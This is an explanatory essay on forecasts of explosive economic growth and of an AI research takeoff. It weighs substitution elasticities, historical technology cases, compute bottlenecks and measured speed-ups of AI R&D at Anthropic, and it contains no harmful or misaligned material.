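Some jobs may stay human because customers prefer a person, or because the law requires one. These jobs could slow GDP growth even if they don't limit physical production. Bayesian Investor is right that they need not limit production, since a robot factory doesn't need kindergarten teachers to build more robots. But GDP growth weights each product by what people spend on it. If people spent 80 percent of their income on human services that never improved, and the output of everything else rose by 50 percent a year, GDP would grow by only about 10 percent a year. Similarly, the output of light grew enormously while its contribution to growth shrank.

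### How soon will robots follow?

The blog Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to robots. It expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, and interprets Jones's slow scenario as delaying this until the 2040s or later. It argues that robot software can now learn about as well as people do, so the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. Its main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete on a computer, a trend it expects to extend to physical work.

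Self-driving cars are a reason for caution. Jones dates them from a 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by the US military's research agency. More than twenty years later, people still do nearly all the driving. Most of those years came before today's general-purpose AI, so the next robot may take less time. But tractors also needed about twenty years of ordinary engineering before they could do most of a horse's work.

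Cheap robots also have to be built in large numbers. If a factory made a million robots in its first year and doubled its output every year, the total would pass 100 million in the seventh year. The US workforce, for comparison, is about 170 million. Such growth in output would be fast by historical standards. If a robot worked perfectly in 2030, very high economic growth would be possible by 2040, but only if factories, mines and power plants could all expand nearly as fast as robot output.

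Bayesian Investor's further claim, that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, is only half right. If energy becomes the scarce input, companies can build more power plants, whereas they can't increase the number of people. But σ still determines how much the slowest input holds back the rest. If energy is essential and its supply grows by 15 percent a year, output can't keep growing by 30 percent a year unless people learn to use energy much more efficiently.

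### Can people buy their way around a bottleneck?

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti's January draft for assuming that ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern. In practice, the more a bottleneck costs, the more inventors earn by removing it.

The history of the tractor supports Coey's argument. Farmers still needed horses to cultivate corn and cotton, so manufacturers built the Farmall, which could do that work. Shipping containers also support it, because they removed most of the work of loading ships instead of making dockworkers faster. Drug research is a counterexample. A company could save a fortune on failed trials if it could better predict whether a drug would treat Alzheimer's disease, yet the tests for predicting this remain poor.

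Jones and Tonetti could also reply that inventors were already trying to remove bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023. Their model matches the pace of automation in those years, so it already includes what such efforts usually achieve. Coey's criticism applies only if AI makes inventors better at removing bottlenecks than they used to be. That is plausible where the obstacle is a shortage of ideas, but less plausible where the obstacle is the time needed to follow patients.

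Their model allows for new methods. It treats tilling the soil as one task, whether a farmer does it by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor. A way around a bottleneck therefore counts as a machine getting better at the old task.

Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate input that firms can accumulate. This would change less than it seems, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines fully replace workers within a task and let firms invest in more machines. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that the model reserves for people, and changing the equations can't show whether AI can do those tasks.

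His point about research is stronger. The model assumes that research stays as hard as it was in the past, but AI might make it easier to build on earlier work. In Jones and Tonetti's notation this would raise a parameter, φ, which they set at −2. Raising it to −1.8 is enough to push Φ from 0.95 to 1.02, so that growth eventually explodes. It would not explode soon, though. They give a rough formula for the time until income becomes infinite:

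years = 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

If growth starts at 2 percent, the formula gives a wait of about 2,500 years for a Φ of 1.02 and 50 years for a Φ of 2. It ignores population growth, which would shorten the wait, and the delay from weak links, which lengthens it from 23 years to about 40 in the computing scenario. An early explosion would need a large change in how research works, and Coey acknowledges that the evidence for such a change is still anecdotal.

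He also suggests that AI may make people better at the tasks they keep. A teacher with a good AI assistant might teach more children well, which would strengthen the weak link without removing it. Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates count against this, since they show workers barely improving at their own tasks. But if machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the same estimates would allow growth of up to 1.1 percent a year from better workers and other sources.

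### What each historical case supports

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini 2025) argues that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about the history of technology. Its survey includes a forecast by the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 how regularly coal production doubled and proposed a general law of acceleration. By 1909 he expected progress to become almost infinitely fast no later than 2025. Coal production did not keep doubling, and American incomes continued to grow by about 2 percent a year.

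The table shows which kind of forecast each case favours.

| Case | What it bears on | Which forecast it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Whether people keep wanting more | Cheap input: spending shrank to 0.2 percent of income |
| Steam power | How fast new machines spread | Cheap input for at least 80 years, though British growth did later speed up |
| Horses | What happens when machines can do every task | Replacement, over about four decades |
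| Railways | Whether gains can exceed the cost share | More than the cost-share rule predicts, but far from explosive |
| Factory electricity | How long firms take to reorganise | Cheap input, with a delay of decades |
| Computing | Whether a huge price fall is enough | Cheap input, held back largely by mental work that AI may now do |
| Gene sequencing | Whether cheap research tools speed up results | Cheap input, where experiments on people set the pace |

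Six of the seven cases favour the cheap-input forecasts, but that count is misleading because people still had to do most of the work in those six. Forecasts of explosive growth assume AI will remove that need. Only the horse was fully replaced, and horses were too small a part of the economy to show how full replacement affects growth. The cases are good evidence against very fast growth while many essential tasks still need people, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which almost none do.

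Some of the forecasts will face a clear test by 2030. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario requires growth of 6 or 7 percent that year, and Bayesian Investor expects capable general-purpose robots at about the same time. If growth is still near 2 percent and robots still need people for most physical jobs, both forecasts will have been too early. Growth near 2 percent would be much weaker evidence about the slow scenario, in which growth would have risen by only about 0.1 points.

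## Takeoff forecasts: cheap cognition inside AI research

A takeoff requires only AI research to speed up, whereas explosive growth requires AI that can do nearly every kind of essential work. AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so a shortage of electricians or nurses would not hold it back. But a shortage of anything that AI researchers need and cannot make themselves could still slow it down.

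AI companies have already handed much of their research and development work to AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. The paper estimates that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least two million of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

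### When research speeds itself up

Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, or more capable ones, and those researchers find more algorithms. Against this, each discovery tends to make the next one harder. The paper represents both effects in one equation:

growth rate of software quality ∝ (research effort)^λ ÷ (software quality)^β

λ measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers join, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises in proportion to software quality. The growth rate of software quality is proportional to quality^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ exceeds β. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ ÷ β is the return to research effort.

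Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that r is about 0.32 for the whole economy. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging their results gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

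These estimates are shaky. In two of the three fields, the 90 percent interval includes values well below 1. The data also come from years when companies were adding computing power quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger machines. A λ above 1 is also odd, because it means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as many discoveries, when in practice they duplicate some of each other's work. The high λ mostly affects the timing. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

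### Coal, chips and earlier loops

Other inputs have also helped to make themselves cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strength of such a feedback loop is the product of its links. Each link is the percentage by which one step changes when the step before it changes by 1 percent. Because the links are multiplied together, one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak.

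Newcomen's engine burned coal to pump water out of coal mines, so cheaper coal made pumping cheaper, which made coal cheaper again. Suppose coal was half the cost of pumping, and pumping was a tenth of the cost of coal. A 1 percent fall in the price of coal would then make pumping 0.5 percent cheaper and coal another 0.05 percent cheaper. The next round would lower the price of coal by only 0.0025 percent more. These shares are invented, but the real ones would have to be close to 100 percent for the loop to amplify savings much. Steam power became cheaper only slowly.

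Chips are a closer precedent, because engineers use computers to design them. For about four decades, chips improved by around 35 percent a year while the number of researchers grew by roughly 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 5, far above anything Ho and Whitfill found for AI. This figure overstates the return to labour alone, because the researcher count is derived from spending that also paid for equipment. Even so, if computers could have done all of the designers' work, chip design would probably have met the condition for acceleration.

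The price of computing fell faster in some decades than in others and later slowed its decline, rather than falling ever faster. Computers did only part of the chip design work, so companies had to keep hiring people, and each new generation of chips needed factories that took years to build. AI research has a lower r than chip research, but AI may be able to do a far larger share of the work than computers did in chip design, and a company can use better software almost at once.

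### What if research labour were free?

Computing power for experiments is the most likely bottleneck. A researcher usually has to train a model to test an idea for a better algorithm. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace those experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

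If firms minimise their costs, the elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which their computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. Whitfill and Wu's first specification gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power good substitutes. Their second counts experiments near the size of the firm's largest model instead of raw computing power. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and experiments would be almost perfect complements.

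If σ is above 1, a takeoff on fixed computing power requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power eventually caps research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as software improved. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

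The two specifications give opposite answers because models grew faster than computing got cheaper. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper and a firm gives each researcher 100 times as much of it. Under the first specification, the firm has replaced labour with computing. But if its largest model is also 100 times bigger, each researcher can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much. The firm has kept paying for experiments despite the higher price, which suggests that its researchers could not work without them. The choice between the two specifications therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace big ones.

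Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. That assumption makes the number of full-size experiments the same every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments used 90 percent of research and development computing and final training runs only 10 percent. The first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when Whitfill and Wu measure computing prices another way.

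### Late limits and a better experiment

Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 study of explosive growth, argues that limits on computing power would not constrain a takeoff until it was well under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which he co-wrote, lists several ways around those limits. Researchers could predict more from small experiments, make each experiment more efficient, or work on methods that need less computing power.

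The CES formula from the first section can show how late the limit would take effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour's share of research spending is also a third and computing power stays fixed, research effort rises as follows.

| Research labour | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
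| Doubled | up 5% | up 20% | up 25% | up 30% |
| 100 times as much | up 5% | up 49% | 3.6 times | 20 times |
| Unlimited | up 5% | up 50% | 38 times | no limit |

Davidson's argument works if σ is about 0.9, because research effort could then rise up to 38-fold. It fails if σ is 0.5, because even unlimited free researchers would then raise research effort only 1.5-fold.

Computing power will not stay fixed either. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures in Cunningham and colleagues' paper. But the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the number of full-size experiments a company can run may not rise.

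A laboratory could settle much of this by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment, with AI labour in place of human labour to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. But the table shows that doubling labour gives similar results for any σ from 0.5 to 2.58, and no manager could reliably tell a 20 percent gain from a 30 percent one. A hundredfold increase in labour would clearly separate the values of σ, and AI labour makes an increase that large affordable. The teams would also need to test their discoveries on models of several sizes, to find out whether methods that work on small models also work on large ones.

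### Cheaper researchers and better ones

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* drops the assumption that AI does all the research. It divides progress into efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, and capability gains, which let AI do tasks that only people could do before.

Neither greater efficiency nor greater capability is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, coding might become nearly free, but people would still choose research directions at the old pace, which would limit progress. If AI only becomes more capable, it can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour across them.

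The paper calculates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both must be above 1 for a takeoff. The return for efficiency is the ratio of two logarithmic growth rates. Algorithms become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and research staff at leading laboratories grow about 2.4-fold, which gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45, based mainly on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

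Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the paper's simulations, which vary all the inputs within plausible ranges. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations, and uncertainty about its growth matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. The most useful thing to know for forecasting a takeoff may therefore be how fast AI is getting cheaper at a fixed level of performance, but published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

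The paper says that the 49 percent is not the probability of a takeoff, and the figure probably makes one look more likely than it is. The model leaves out computing power for experiments. Its capability return also looks high, because its inputs imply that the share of research only people can do shrinks by 92 percent a year. At Anthropic, the share of research that AI did not complete largely on its own fell from 99 to 74 percent in five months, equivalent to a fall of about 50 percent a year. Using that rate would cut the capability return to about 1. The comparison is rough, since AI may be able to do some work that Anthropic does not yet trust it with.

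### Measured speed-ups

Cunningham and colleagues look for the threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Given their other estimates, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15 percent for progress to accelerate by itself.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Even the reported figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

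They also describe how an acceleration could stay narrow, widening the gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks, such as optimising algorithms, and on open-ended ones. Progress could also come in spurts, because if AI speeds up only one part of training, the other parts soon account for most of the cost.

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

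*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an early compute limit, but outsiders cannot examine it closely because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

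The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny, are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. In either case, the scores mostly reflect well-defined tasks.

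A takeoff requires each speed-up to produce the next, so a doubling of speed is not yet a takeoff. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Part of normal progress comes from larger training runs, which AI researchers do not speed up directly. If that part is half, software research must be going about 2.4 times as fast. Spread evenly over 16 points on the index, that speed-up is less than 6 percent a point, well below the 15 percent threshold. But if nearly all of it came with the last four points, it is about 24 percent a point, well above the threshold. The average since early 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether the loop can sustain itself now.

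In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. The company had said only that it might pass this threshold imminently. Cotra adds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

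### The November 2026 forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. It defines this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

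This was an abrupt change. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The new forecast uses several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
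| Recent gains in AI's research judgment continue at the same pace | July or September 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's shares of automated work keep rising | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Engineers' self-reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate influenced the group most. Davidson's date assumes that software alone can produce a takeoff, which is the point in dispute. Even on its most aggressive settings, the full model had also given less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues could not work out why it was wrong, so there is little reason to trust its forecast of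 what happens next.

The group's record suggests some caution about its dates but gives no reason to dismiss them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable predictions ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75 percent. In its August model, the AI Futures Project also included the training that companies need before they can use better software, which made very fast takeoffs after full automation less likely.

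A forecast of a superhuman researcher in 2027 seems reasonable if the recent speed-up is real and continues. Whether a takeoff follows depends much more on σ, which no one has measured well. AI labour inside the laboratories is now growing fast enough to provide evidence about it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI labour keeps multiplying while progress settles near twice its old pace, the laboratories have probably reached another bottleneck, most likely computing power for experiments. If the pace doubles again without a matching increase in chips, labour can replace experiments better than the pessimistic estimate implies.
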